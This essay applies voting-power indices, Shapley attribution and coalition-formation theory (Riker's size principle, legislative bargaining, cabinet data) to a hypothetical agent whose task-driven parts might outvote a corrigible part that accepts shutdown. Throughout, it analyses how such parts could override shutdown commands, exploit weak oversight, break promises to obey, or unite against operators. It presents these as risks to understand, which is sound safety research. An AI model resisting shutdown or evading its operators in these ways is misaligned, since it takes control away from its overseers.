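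Real constitutions have had the same flaw. From 1958 to 1972, Luxembourg had one vote in the Council of Ministers of what is now the European Union. A proposal needed 12 votes and every other member had an even number, so Luxembourg's vote could never change the outcome (Numbers and Shapes, *Voting power*). *A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003) notes that Luxembourg gained power when new members joined in 1973, 1981 and 1995, mostly because the weights were set badly. Shapley and Shubik had warned in 1954 that the mathematical structure of a voting system can hide a bias that its designers neither suspected nor intended.

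If an agent's parts combined in a similar way, researchers could not tell from the strength of its disposition to accept shutdown whether that disposition could change a decision. They might find a strong internal representation of the goal "stop when told to" in an agent that always overrides it, or a faint one in an agent whose decisions often depend on it. Training that strengthened C might have no visible effect until C crossed a threshold. Later, slightly strengthening the task parts or adding another could remove C's influence without weakening C's goal.

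### Sharing a prize and deciding an action

The other well-known measure, the Banzhaf index, is the fraction of the ways the other players could vote in which a player's own vote would change the outcome. It ignores the order in which players arrive. With weights of 49, 49 and 2, the other two parts can vote in four ways, and C's vote matters in the two where they disagree, so its score is 1/2. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, trace the idea to Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist, who published it in 1946. The American lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965.

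Rescaling the Banzhaf scores to add up to 1 often brings them close to the Shapley–Shubik scores. Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, gives an example with a quota of 51 and weights of 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15. The largest player has 45% of the power on the Shapley–Shubik index and 44% on the rescaled Banzhaf index. For each of the three smallest players, the figures are 11.7% and 12%. The two indices also rank the players in the same order in any weighted voting game.

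Felsenthal and Machover argue that the Shapley–Shubik index estimates a player's share of a fixed prize that the winners divide, while Penrose's and Banzhaf's approach measures influence over whether a proposal passes. They endorse the sociologist James Coleman's 1971 objection to the Shapley–Shubik index, which is that a committee usually decides on an action whose consequences the winners cannot divide among themselves as they please. A shutdown command is this kind of decision, since the agent either stops or continues, and the result affects all its parts. The Shapley–Shubik index is more suitable when the winners get something divisible, such as compute.

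When three equal parts switch from majority voting to unanimity, each part's Shapley–Shubik index stays at 1/3, but its unscaled Banzhaf score falls from 1/2 to 1/4. The score falls because under unanimity a part's vote matters only if both of the others vote yes.

Even this score combines two abilities that matter very differently for shutdown, which Coleman measured separately. The power to prevent action is the chance that a player could have blocked a proposal that passed, and the power to initiate action is the chance that it could have made a failed proposal pass. Under majority voting among three equal parts, both are 1/2. Under unanimity, the power to prevent rises to 1, but the power to initiate falls to 1/7, because C is the sole opponent in only one of the seven ways a proposal can fail.

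C's influence depends on what the agent does when its parts disagree. If they must all agree before the agent continues after a shutdown command, C can always stop it. If they must all agree before it shuts down, either A or B can keep it running.

All these figures measure only the power that the rules give C, on the assumption that every order, or every combination of votes, is equally likely. Napel defends this assumption for comparing the roles that a rule assigns, but concedes that it may do little to predict a particular vote. The assumption is especially doubtful for shutdown, because A and B both lose from an early stop. Napel suggests that the most enthusiastic players support a proposal first, and that the last one needed can extract concessions. If the proposal is to ignore a command, A and B would presumably join first. With weights of 49, 49 and 2, they would win before C joined,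 so C would never be pivotal, even though the figures give it a third of the power.

A lasting agreement between A and B would have the same effect. Felsenthal and Machover point out that when players commit to voting together, they create a new game in which a single large player replaces them. A and B would become a bloc with 98 votes, and C's power would fall from a third to zero.

### Attributing behaviour to parts of a network

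The weights in these examples are given in advance. In a neural network, researchers have to find out how much each component matters, and some use the Shapley value to do it. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues introduced multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (2004). An experimenter disables different combinations of elements and measures the system's performance each time. The intact elements form a coalition, the performance is its value, and the Shapley formula gives each element's contribution. Keinan and colleagues demonstrated the method on a model of a nervous system and on data from experiments that temporarily deactivated brain areas. Ghorbani and Zou's *Neuron Shapley* (2020) applied the same kind of attribution to individual units in deep neural networks.

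Testing components in combination matters because they can cover for one another. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* compares a network to an orchestra. Removing one violinist may change little because the others cover the part, but removing all the strings would ruin the performance. In the same way, if many units of an agent each helped it obey shutdown commands, disabling them one at a time could make them all look unimportant.

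The number of combinations doubles with every added element, so researchers either use few elements or estimate the values from a sample. *Characterizing dynamic functional connectivity subnetwork contributions in narrative classification with Shapley values* uses seven brain subnetworks, few enough to calculate exactly over all 128 combinations. The value of each combination is a model's accuracy when the connections of the excluded subnetworks are set to zero. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* applies the analysis to all the neurons and connections of an artificial network. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* covers 150 brain areas, plus one region for the rest of the brain.

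To use this method on a corrigible part, researchers would have to choose carefully what to measure. A component that interrupts work could have a negative value for task performance and a large positive value for obeying shutdown commands. The orchestra study notes that the ordinary Shapley value is a single figure for a whole performance and doesn't show when a player contributed. If C mattered only in the few seconds after a command, its average over a long session could be close to zero. The study also finds that a unit's activity doesn't always match its causal contribution, which supports the lesson from voting.

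A high Shapley value still would not show that a component bargains with the others. In *Game theoretical mapping of white matter contributions to visuospatial attention*, the players are bundles of nerve fibres in stroke patients, and a coalition is whichever bundles the stroke spared. The bundles do not choose to join a coalition, and they receive no payoff that they could compare with an alternative. The same calculation would split the credit for a car's movement equally between the engine and the wheels, even though car parts do not bargain.

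The formula itself doesn't imply bargaining either. Felsenthal and Machover call it a mistake to think that the Shapley value rests on a model in which players actually arrive in random order and demand what they add. The axioms justify the value without that model. Garrido-Merchán matches the Shapley value to the problem of assigning credit among learning agents, and the core to the stability of a credit scheme, but warns that two models can share a form without having the same solutions.

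Evidence that the parts bargain would have to show them responding to alternatives they never use. Suppose engineers add a backup circuit that works only when C is disabled and raises what A and B can earn without C from 80 to 95. C's Shapley value falls from 23.3 to 18.3, because the experimenter's tests include cases in which C is disabled. If the network is an ordinary mechanism, its behaviour with C intact should not change. If A and B were bargaining and knew about the backup, they could demand more from C, and the intact agent might obey fewer shutdown commands.

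## Would a smaller winning coalition form without the corrigible part?

Voting weights and power indices describe what C could do under a given rule, but they don't predict which coalition will form. If A and B can control the agent on their own, they may still include C or may prefer to keep everything for themselves. The best-known prediction comes from the political scientist William Riker, who argued in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962) that winners keep their coalitions as small as they can.

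### The size principle

Under Riker's size principle, only minimum winning coalitions occur if four conditions hold. The game is zero-sum, so whatever the winners gain, the losers lose. Players can make side payments to one another, have perfect information, and are rational, which for Riker meant choosing the course that brings more money, power or success. For real politics, Riker offered a looser version, in which people form coalitions "just as large as they believe will ensure winning and no larger". In *Looking for "a genuine science of Politics"*, Damiani (2026) explains that Riker's side payments included promises about future decisions and even threats of reprisal. Shubik, who refereed the manuscript, objected that a threat is part of a player's strategy rather than a payment.

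A game with five equal players shows how the argument works. A coalition of three wins 30 from the other two, and a coalition of four wins 20 from the fifth. All five together win nothing, because nobody is left to take from.

| Size of winning coalition | Total gain | Each winner's equal share | Each loser's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 10 | 15 |
| 4 | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | no losers |

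If four players have formed a coalition, any three of them can expel the fourth and raise their own shares from 5 to 10. They gain because they split the winnings among fewer members and have one more loser to take from. If the prize were fixed, only the first reason would apply, but the three would still gain by expelling the fourth. Riker allowed for a prize that grows as members join, up to some peak size, and in that case he ruled out only coalitions larger than that size. A part that adds enough to the total is therefore not surplus, even if the others could win without it.

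Riker gave another reason for expelling members, based on American history. After the War of 1812 the Federalist Party almost disappeared, and nearly everyone claimed to belong to the Democratic-Republicans. Riker reasoned that the leader of such a party could not satisfy its conflicting interests, and would do better to choose one and let the others leave. His reasoning would apply to an agent whose task parts want to continue while C wants to stop, even if the parts could not transfer utility to each other.

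### When the largest player misses out

Suppose five parties have 5, 40, 26, 25 and 4 seats in a parliament of 100. Three pairs have a majority: 40 with 26 (66 seats), 40 with 25 (65), and 26 with 25 (51). The two small parties never change the result.

If partners share power in proportion to their seats, the 26-seat party gets 39% of the power by joining the largest party but 51% by joining the 25-seat party. The 25-seat party gets 38% with the largest party and 49% with the 26-seat party. The two therefore choose each other, leaving the largest party in opposition.

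A corrigible part, C, could lose its place in the same way by becoming stronger. C would belong to the smallest winning coalition if it were in the position of the party with 25 seats, but not if it were in the position of the party with 40. It would be sure of a place again only if it held a majority by itself.

However, this prediction depends on the proportional division, a rule the sociologist William Gamson proposed in 1961. Frechette, Kagel and Morelli (2003), in *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining*, note that it leads players to favour the winning coalition with the fewest seats. But the three larger parties have equal bargaining power, since any two of them can win. The largest could offer the party with 26 seats 55% of the power, and both would be better off than if the smaller pair formed a coalition. The other parties could make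 counter-offers, because the core of this game is empty.

### The dispute over the proof

Riker argued mostly in words. Oskar Morgenstern advised Princeton University Press to reject his manuscript, complaining that even its outline of game theory was "full of misunderstandings and gaps". Damiani agrees that Riker never proved a rigorous theorem.

The five-player game above comes from a critic, Butterworth (1971), whose *A Research Note on the Size of Winning Coalitions* pointed out that a member facing expulsion would give the others something to let it stay. In the coalition of four, the fourth member has 5 and would end up with −15 if the others expelled it. It can therefore give each of the other three an extra 6 and accept −13. They then have 11 each, more than the 10 they would get by expelling it, so the coalition of four survives. Butterworth concluded that the number of players who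 can gain is limited, but that a winning coalition may also contain members who lose.

Riker replied that the three gainers were receiving 33, although a coalition of three is worth only 30. This is unconvincing, because the extra 3 comes from the fourth member, who is still in the coalition.

Shepsle (1974), in *On the Size of Winning Coalitions*, pointed out that neither Riker nor Butterworth had specified which outcomes count as stable. Using the stable set does not determine the coalition's size. In this game, it gives three players 10 each and lets the other two divide a loss of 30, with neither losing more than 20. A result of 10, 10, 10, −10 and −20 is therefore consistent with a coalition of three or with a coalition of four in which the fourth member pays to belong. Shepsle added a stricter test, in which players can object to a division by proposing another coalition, and those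 who would suffer can make counter-proposals. Only coalitions of exactly three, with equal gains and equal losses, passed.

Shepsle pointed out in his rejoinder, *Minimum Winning Coalitions Reconsidered* (1974), that the one player excluded from Butterworth's coalition of four can also try to break it up by forming a new coalition with two of the winners. That player has 30 to bargain with, the 20 it would otherwise lose plus the 10 it would receive as a winner. For example, it could offer two of the winners 12 each and keep 6. The two players left out could then do the same. Shepsle concluded that bargaining pushes coalitions towards the minimum size but does not keep them there.

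The rejoinder also credits Richard McKelvey with showing that the size principle follows at once if every group within a coalition must receive at least what it could win alone. In a coalition of four, each group of three would need 30. Each member belongs to three of the four groups, so the coalition would need 40, but it has only 20. In Butterworth's example, the paying member and two of its partners have 9 between them and could win 30 by leaving.

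Frohlich (1975), in *The Instability of Minimum Winning Coalitions*, identified when payments like Butterworth's can succeed. Larger coalitions are ruled out only if the players outside a minimum winning coalition gain nothing by combining. In Butterworth's game they do gain, because a player alone against the other four loses 20, but two who combine lose 30 between them instead of 40. If combining did not help, a coalition of three would win 40. A fourth member would then lose 20 if expelled, and even if it accepted that whole loss to stay, the other three would get only the 40 they could win without it.

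Hardin (1976), in *Hollow Victory*, similarly concluded that Riker's proof works only for a very restricted class of games. In one example, four players have payoffs of 26, 26, 26 and −28. The first three would win more by themselves than the 50 that all four win together, but they would be worse off if they evicted the fourth, because they would lose its payments. Hardin also doubted that either Riker's or Butterworth's principle applied to large bodies. Riker returned to the question in *The Minimum Winning Coalition* (1977), this time using a solution concept based on objections and counter-objections.

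For an agent with only three parts, Riker's argument holds despite these criticisms. If A and B exclude C, C has no other excluded part to combine with. Suppose A and B would take 20 from C. C could offer them at most 20 to be admitted, which they could take without admitting it. In an agent with five equal parts, C might combine with another excluded part and reduce what the winners could take, making its offer to join more attractive. But C might then still lose after joining, like Butterworth's fourth member.

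### Which part is left out?

Even where the size principle holds, it predicts only the size of the winning coalition, not which parts will be in it. With three equal parts, every pair is a minimum winning coalition. Riker accepted that the theory cannot predict which pair will win.

Riker's own account of the US presidential election of 1824 has the same gap. The House of Representatives decided the election in 1825, with one vote for each of the 24 states. At the decisive stage, Riker credited John Quincy Adams with 9 states, Andrew Jackson with 7, and William Crawford and Henry Clay with 4 each. Adams could reach exactly the 13 he needed with either Crawford or Clay. He won with Clay's support, but nobody could have predicted from the numbers alone that his partner would be Clay rather than Crawford.

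Baron and Ferejohn (1989), in *Bargaining in Legislatures*, modelled how a majority forms. In the three-player version that Frechette and colleagues solve, a random draw picks one player to propose a division of a prize. The players then vote, and the proposal passes if it gets two votes. If it fails, another draw picks a proposer, and the process repeats until a proposal passes. The solution assumes that players use the same strategy in every round.

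If A, B and C are equally likely to propose, each can expect a third of the prize when a vote fails and the process starts again. A proposer therefore needs to offer a third to only one other part and can keep two-thirds, leaving the remaining part with nothing. On average, each part, including C, proposes a third of the time, receives the offer a third of the time, and gets nothing a third of the time.

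In this model, A and B could not keep excluding C. If they always chose each other, and C chose each of them equally often when it proposed, A and B could each expect 40% of the prize and C only 20%. Because being excluded lowers C's expected share, C would accept 20%, while B would demand 40%. A would therefore do better by choosing C.

When any two parts can win, a part's voting weight doesn't affect how often it is included, but its chance of proposing does. In one case that Frechette and colleagues analyse, two players have 45 votes each and the third has 9. Each proposes in proportion to its votes, so the smallest player proposes only one time in eleven. In the symmetric solution, the larger players choose it as a partner 90% of the time, and it belongs to about 91% of winning coalitions, though its expected share is still a third. A corrigible part that rarely made proposals, perhaps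 because shutdown requests are rare, might therefore be included more often than the task parts.

Halving the prize after each failed vote changes the shares to five-sixths for the proposer and one-sixth for its partner. Each part is still left out a third of the time if all are equally likely to propose.

### Distance between the parts

In the Baron–Ferejohn model, A chooses between B and C only by how small a share each will accept. Parts with different goals would probably have other reasons to prefer one partner over another. The political scientist Robert Axelrod argued in 1970 that parties look for partners with similar policies. If we arrange the parties along a line by policy, a coalition is connected when it includes everyone between its two outermost members. Axelrod expected winning coalitions to be connected and to contain nobody who could leave without breaking the connection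 or losing the majority. A party in the middle can therefore belong even when the others don't need its votes.

The parts of an agent might be arranged by how readily they would accept a shutdown, from 0 for never to 10 for always. Suppose A is at 1, B at 3 and C at 10, and any two can win. The connected pairs are A with B and B with C. B is much closer to A, so it would normally choose A, leaving C out even though all three votes count equally. If B were at 7, it would be closer to C, and A would be left out instead. C's inclusion would thus depend on B's position.

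C would be in a better position if the line ran from a part that tries to stay on no matter what to a part that tries to get itself switched off. C would lie between them because it wants the operators to decide, so every connected majority of these three parts would include it. But when both task parts merely dislike interruptions, C is at one end.

With four parts on a line and three needed for a majority, the only connected majorities are {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4}. Brams, Jones and Kilgour (2002) use an example of this kind in *Single-Peakedness and Disconnected Coalitions* to show that neither majority has to be stable. If part 2 is closer to part 1 and part 3 is closer to part 4, each majority contains a middle part that would prefer the other majority. The end parts can then keep replacing each other while both middle parts always belong.

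A player in the middle can still be left out. Brams and colleagues note that two distant players might join forces if this lets them win and a smaller player between them could not provide enough votes. They also show that a coalition can skip someone in the middle without any such strategy, when the players agree on the order of positions but disagree about the distances. Player 2 might think that player 3 is close to player 4, while player 3 thinks the two are far apart. If all the players' preferences fit one map with the same distances, the first majority to form is connected in both of the bargaining processes they study. With more players, a smaller proportion of possible preferences fits such a map.

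### Riker's conditions inside an agent

Whether the size principle applies to a corrigible part depends first on what the winners are deciding. Processing time in a given hour is close to zero-sum, since A cannot use what C is using. But suppose a shutdown command arrives, and A, B and another task part, D, all want to continue. A and B lose nothing by including D, because their tasks continue whether two parts or three vote for it, so they have no reason to expel D to keep the coalition small. They would overrule C because C wants to stop. Fixing each part's share of compute in advance would therefore remove Riker's motive for keeping the coalition small but leave the disagreement about stopping.

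The total at stake can also depend on what C does after losing. Riker applied the zero-sum assumption only to decisions that the losers would accept rather than quit the group. If C could warn the operators, that would be its equivalent of quitting, and A and B might lose everything they had won. But C is not guaranteed a place in the winning coalition just because the game is not zero-sum. Shubik's referee report argued that players can have strictly opposed interests even when their gains and losses do not cancel out, and that much of Riker's analysis would still hold.

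A and B could make side payments to each other in compute, but C wants the agent to obey commands, and the main thing it can offer in exchange is to insist on this less often. If C joined the coalition on those terms, it would become less corrigible.

The rationality condition may be easier to satisfy than it looks. Riker thought that institutions reward politicians who act as if they calculate, even if not all of them do. Training could have a similar effect on an agent's parts, but it rewards the agent's behaviour, which does not necessarily improve when a part gains control. If the developers penalise the agent for ignoring shutdown commands, training might remove a habit of excluding C even though A and B gained from it.

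C is more likely to be included when the information condition fails. In an example of Riker's, two blocs have 48 votes each, five players are independent, and 51 votes are needed to win. Each bloc needs three independents, but its leader can't be sure they will keep their word, so the leader has reason to approach four or five. Riker concluded that coalitions grow as information gets worse. If A were unsure of B's support, it might include C as insurance. Parts of one network might have more information about each other than politicians do, because they can share internal signals, but they might also have no way to judge each other's strength. As Damiani points out, allowing for uncertainty makes the principle hard to test, since any oversized coalition can be explained by its members' uncertainty.

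### When could A and B exclude C reliably?

Suppose A and B can win without C, and C earns nothing alone. For A and B to exclude C reliably, including it must not raise the total, so v(AB) must be at least v(ABC). C must also be unable to attract either of them away. C could offer A almost everything that the two of them would earn together, so A must already have at least v(AC). For the same reason, B must have at least v(BC). A and B can both have enough only if

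v(AB) ≥ v(AC) + v(BC).

When the parts divide a fixed prize of 100 by majority, each pair is worth 100. The condition fails because A and B are worth 100 together, less than the 200 that C's two pairs are worth in total. Some part will probably be left out, but there's no reason to expect it always to be C. In the running game, both conditions fail because C adds 20 to the total and its two pairs are worth 100 in total, more than the 80 that A and B are worth together.

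Distance between the parts can change this. Suppose A, B and C are again at 1, 3 and 10, and each unit of disagreement between partners reduces their prize of 100 by k. If the widest gap sets the reduction for all three together, the grand coalition is worth no more than A with C.

| Cost per unit of disagreement (k) | A and B | B and C | A and C | Can C attract A or B away? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
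| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | yes |
| 5 | 90 | 65 | 55 | yes |
| 8 | 84 | 44 | 28 | no |

When k is below about 7.1, C can always offer A or B enough to make up for the disagreement. Above that, A and B can divide their earnings so that C has nothing better to offer either of them.

Weak oversight can have the same effect even when the distances are equal. In the earlier game with a 3% chance of detection, A and B expect to earn more as a pair than all three would earn together. C would earn nothing in a pair with either of them, so it cannot draw one away from the other.

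## How often do minimum winning coalitions form in parliaments and experiments?

Riker's principle began as a claim about politics, and parliaments provide the longest record for testing it. When no party wins a majority, the parties can form a minimal winning coalition or a surplus coalition, which includes at least one party it doesn't need for a majority. They can also form a minority government, which holds half of the seats or fewer and needs votes from parties outside it.

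### The cabinet record

Crombez (1994), in *Minority Governments, Minimal Winning Coalitions and Surplus Majorities in Parliamentary Systems*, counted 184 governments that formed in this situation in eleven democracies. Only 74 were minimal winning coalitions, while 77 were minority governments and 33 were surplus coalitions. The earlier studies that Crombez cites found similar proportions, with almost a fourth surplus coalitions and more than a third minority governments. The share of minimal winning coalitions varied widely by country, from all 11 governments in Luxembourg and 14 of 15 in Germany to 3 of 23 in Denmark and 4 of 37 in Italy.

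Two newer datasets cover more countries. In *Preliminary Insights into the Formation of Minimal Winning Coalitions in Western Europe*, Improta (2023) classified 698 cabinets, including single-party majority cabinets. *The formalisation of minority governments* covers 469 cabinets, all from parliaments where no party had a majority, but doesn't separate minimal winning coalitions from surplus ones.

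| Sample | Minimal winning | Surplus | Minority | One-party majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 countries, 1945–1992 | 40% | 18% | 42% | left out |
| 20 countries, 1945–2021 | 28.5% | 31% | 24% | 16.5% |
| 27 countries, 1970–2019 | 62% for both types together | | 38% | left out |

The higher share of surplus coalitions in the second row probably reflects the choice of countries more than change over time. Improta includes France, where surplus coalitions are the most common type, and Switzerland, which has never had a minimal winning coalition. Crombez studied neither country. Leaving out one-party majorities raises Improta's figure for minimal winning coalitions to only about 34%.

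Improta finds that minimal winning and surplus coalitions were about equally common until 1969, and that surplus coalitions became more common in the economically difficult years of 1970–1989 and 2008–2021. Minority governments have also become more common. Thürk and Stecker (2023), in *Flexibel, stabil und effektiv?*, report that they made up about 25% of all governments in the 1980s and more than 33% in the 2010s, across 30 democracies. In the Netherlands, more than half of the governments in Crombez's sample included at least one party they did not need for a majority, but in January 2026 three Dutch parties announced that they would form a minority government, according to an update to Universiteit Leiden's *How minority governments could benefit the Netherlands* (2025).

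Armingeon, Engler and colleagues' *Supplement to the Comparative Political Data Set* (2025) is the most up-to-date classification and covers 36 countries up to 2023. For each year, it records the type of government that was in office longest, so a count of its years would give more weight to durable governments and would not be comparable with the counts of cabinets above.

Samoilova's (2026) master's thesis, *Beyond Seat Share*, tested the principle in another way, by asking which parties enter government across 626 elections in 37 democracies. Adding a party's Banzhaf or Shapley–Shubik index to its share of seats consistently improved the predictions, but adding either of two indices that count only minimal winning coalitions did not. Samoilova attributes this to those indices' assumption that parties avoid surplus partners, which real parties often don't do.

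### Who counts as a member?

Denmark seems to fit Riker's theory worst, though this depends on which parties count as coalition members. *The Parliamentary Basis of Danish Governments* (Damgaard, 1969) covers 1901 to 1968 and counts support parties as members. These parties held no ministries but kept a government in office at crucial votes, usually in return for policy concessions.

Most of the resulting majorities still exceeded the minimum by one to nine seats. But Danish parties voted as blocs, so a government could not recruit part of a party to reach the exact number it needed. When whole parties are the units, every winning coalition was minimal except for two overwhelming majorities, which Damgaard treated separately.

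Both of those oversized majorities shrank. The Reform-Liberal Party held about two-thirds of the seats in the early 1900s, until its leaders expelled a group that later became the Radicals, leaving the party with the smallest possible majority. The all-party government formed after the German occupation ended in May 1945 lasted barely half a year. A Liberal minority government replaced it, and two support parties gave it an exact minimal majority.

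This is the best evidence for the size principle in the cabinet record, although Damgaard made the test easier by excluding small parties that the others refused to work with. Some Danish governments also had no lasting majority of any kind, which a theory about winning coalitions cannot explain. In the 27-country dataset, 61 of the 179 minority cabinets had a long-term agreement with support parties that gave them a majority, and counting those as majority coalitions reduces the share of minority cabinets from 38% to 25%.

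### Votes on bills

The size principle is much less accurate when legislators vote on laws. Hardin found that roll calls in the US House of Representatives "overwhelmingly" violated it. More than a fifth of the votes were nearly unanimous, and Hardin estimated the mean majority in one set of roll calls at about 74%. David Koehler, who collected those data, had argued that the principle explained them. Damgaard notes that the Danish parliament passed most government bills unanimously or by broad agreement, even while the parties competed for office.

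A cabinet has a limited number of ministries to share out, but a bill usually takes effect in the same way whether 51% or 90% vote for it. An agent's decision to ignore a shutdown command is more like a bill, so we could learn little from the size of the majority behind it about whether the parts were competing for control.

### Majority bargaining in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments remove most of the influences that affect outcomes in parliaments, such as policy, reputation and the next election. Participants divide a sum of money under fixed rules, usually those of Baron and Ferejohn, and are paid according to the result. In *The determinants of multilateral bargaining*, Baranski and Morton (2021) pooled all the majority-rule experiments of this type up to 2018. Minimum winning coalitions were the most common type of coalition, proposers asked for more than they gave others, and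 most groups agreed without delay. Outcomes moved closer to the theoretical solution as players gained experience and when they could talk to each other.

Proposers in experiments take less than theory predicts. With five equal players and no penalty for delay, a proposer should keep 60%, give two partners 20% each and give the other two players nothing. *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (Agranov, 2020) reviews an early test with five-member committees in which proposers took much less than their predicted share, even after playing many times. The bare majority was the most common coalition when a proposal went straight to a vote, but larger coalitions were frequent when another member could first offer an amendment. In *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg (2015) found that first proposals fail more often in larger groups, which delays agreement.

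Proposers may show restraint partly because they fear revenge. Baranski and Morton found that after a proposal failed, players retaliated against the proposer and those who had supported it. The standard solution does not allow for such retaliation.

Another reason is that players find it hard to work out who is in a weak position. Suppose A, B and C have 100 to divide by majority vote. A proposes first, then B if A's proposal fails, then C if B's fails. If all three proposals fail, they receive 20, 30 and 30 respectively. C is in a weak position, even though in the last round it could win A's vote by offering 20 and keep 80. B would foresee this and, in the second round, offer A 20, keep 80 and leave C out. C can therefore expect nothing if A's proposal fails, so it has no reason to reject any proposal from A. In theory, A keeps the full 100 with C's support.

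Agranov, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining*, tested three-player games of this kind with one, two or three rounds, using only results from players who already had experience. They counted an offer as a minimal winning coalition if exactly one other player would get at least 5%. At the California Institute of Technology, the results were:

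| Rounds | Offers that included one partner | Proposer's average share with a weak partner | Near-equal splits with a weak partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 77% | 9% |
| 2 | about the same | 69% | 7% |
| 3 | 77% | just over 50% | 62% |

Complexity made the split much more equal but had less effect on the size of the coalition. In the three-round games, about three-quarters of the offers still left someone out. At the University of California, Irvine, complexity also affected which player was left out. In one-round games, 99% of the two-player offers went to the weaker partner, but in three-round games only 54% did, even when everyone knew the order of proposers.

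If these results carried over to an agent, a corrigible part would be safer from exploitation when the parts could not calculate their bargaining positions, but not much safer from exclusion. It is doubtful that they would carry over, because voters in the complex experimental games began to care about fairness, and an agent's parts might not.

### Language models as bargainers

Language models have played similar games. In Ali's *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026), separate calls to one model represented three groups, each instructed to get the best payoff for its group. One representative made the final offer, and all three voted on it. If the offer failed, each group received a fallback payoff. GPT-4.1 played 12 games in which the groups' interests conflicted, each under two message conditions. Every game had eight possible plans, and exactly one would leave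 all three groups better off than the fallback.

Under majority rule, 15 of the 24 final offers passed, and each left one group worse off than no deal would have. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both benefited everyone. In six other games, where the groups' interests coincided, the models always agreed on the best plan. The models therefore left a group out only when they had something to gain by it, as Riker would have expected.

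A second experiment used Qwen3-Next-80B and a unanimity rule. In all 60 games, the representative whose group stood to lose from the proposer's favourite plan asked for a plan that benefited everyone. The proposer offered such a plan only 6 times, and the threatened representative vetoed the other 54 offers. When another copy of the proposer saw how many groups would gain from each plan, it offered a mutually beneficial one 31 times. Many of the failures therefore came from poor proposals rather than real conflict, since a plan everyone could accept was always available.

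The bargainers were copies of a model with assigned roles, so their behavior shows how a model bargains on behalf of others, but not whether parts within one network bargain at all.

### Why coalitions differ from the minimum

The evidence suggests several reasons why coalitions end up larger or smaller than Riker predicted. Applying any of them to an agent's parts is an analogy, because the evidence comes from parties, legislators and experimental participants.

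Surplus partners can protect a government against defection. In a minimal winning coalition, any member can threaten to bring the government down unless it gets more. In Crombez's model, the largest of three parties can avoid this by including both of the others. If one leaves, the largest party can continue with the other, so both partners accept less than a single indispensable partner would demand.

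By analogy, a leading task part A might include C so that B could not demand concessions by threatening to leave. C would have little bargaining power, since A could also replace C with B. The argument also requires A to have the first chance to rebuild the coalition after a defection. If B and C could form their own coalition before A responded, A's threat to replace either of them would no longer be effective.

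Riker attributed oversized coalitions to uncertainty about who will keep their word. That explanation could also apply to an agent's parts, but it does not fit Denmark well, because party discipline there left little doubt about how anyone would vote.

Agreement on policy can make coalitions smaller as well as larger. A large party near the political centre may not need to share ministries, because other parties will support its policies anyway. Crombez found that minority governments were more likely when the largest party was bigger and more central. However, these two factors predicted the type of government correctly in only 47% of cases, compared with 42% for guessing "minority" every time.

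Some parties also care more about one policy than about holding office. *The formalisation of minority governments* found tentative evidence that regional and ethnic-minority parties tend to support a government from outside rather than join it, in return for concessions to their region or group.

This may be the closest parliamentary parallel to a corrigible part. C could leave the tasks and the compute to A and B and support them on everything else, in return for a lasting promise that the agent will stop when told to. C would get what it wants without belonging to the governing coalition in the usual sense. But such deals are easiest when the partners care about different things, and A and B also care about being interrupted. If they looked for a new majority on each issue, as many minority governments do, they could overrule C whenever a shutdown command arrived.

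An outside threat can also enlarge a coalition, as it did in occupied Denmark. David Rohde reported a similar pattern in the US Supreme Court, where large majorities were unusually common in cases that threatened the court. Hardin objected that Rohde had sorted the cases subjectively. In an agent, A and B might similarly include C to reassure the operators, or all the parts that dislike shutdown might unite against the operators.

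Tim Groseclose and James Snyder gave a less obvious reason in 1996, which is that a large majority can be cheaper to hold than a small one. In their model, a leader pays for votes first, and a rival then tries to buy back just enough of them to win. Suppose there are five voters who care only about payment, three votes are enough to win, and the rival can spend 12:

| Votes the leader buys | Votes the rival must take back | Payment per voter | Leader's total cost |
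|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 12 | 36 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 24 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 20 |

With only three votes, the leader must pay each voter as much as the rival's whole budget, because losing any one of them would mean defeat. Each spare vote forces the rival to divide its budget among more voters, so the leader can pay each voter less.

Similarly, the leader and the rival could be two task parts that offer compute for votes, with C as one of the five voters. If the leader wanted the agent to ignore a shutdown command, C would presumably demand extra compute. Getting the fifth vote would save the leader 4 units, so it would include C only if that extra were below 4. Without a rival, the leader would have no reason to seek a spare vote.

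## What happens if the parts cannot enforce agreements with each other?

The core and Riker's size principle both assume that agreements bind. If A and B break away from C and agree to take 40 each, the theory assumes both will keep the bargain, but no court would make them do so inside an agent. Ngo raises this problem in *Coalitional agency*, and expects later versions of an agent to come under heavy pressure to break promises that earlier versions made, especially burdensome promises based on bad mistakes. The earlier versions would usually have been too unsophisticated to predict whether their successors would comply.

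C can sometimes keep its place even when agreements cannot be enforced. A and B need to trust each other to remove C, and in some cases they cannot. The lack of enforcement is still a risk to C, since A and B could promise to obey shutdown commands and then ignore them.

### Ruling coalitions without promises

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006), in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, modelled groups such as juntas, where no institution enforces political bargains. Each player has a fixed amount of power, and a coalition's power is the sum of its members' power. Any coalition with more than half of the group's power can expel everyone else permanently. A coalition with more than half of the remaining power can then do the same. When the expulsions stop, the remaining members divide a prize by a rule set in advance, for example in proportion to their power. Players therefore cannot make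 binding promises to give each other a larger share or not to expel each other later.

Four axioms determine which coalition ends up in power:

- Inclusion: every group has a ruling coalition, made up of its own members.
- Power: the ruling coalition has more than half of the group's power.
- Self-enforcement: if the ruling coalition were the whole group, it would stay intact.
- Rationality: among the coalitions that meet the other conditions, the one with the least total power rules.

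The rationality axiom follows from how the winners share the prize. Suppose two coalitions could each take over. Both have a majority, so they have at least one member in common. Any common member would get a larger proportion of the prize in the coalition with less total power, and the other members of that coalition would get nothing if the stronger one took over. Everyone in the weaker coalition therefore prefers it, and together they have enough power to impose it.

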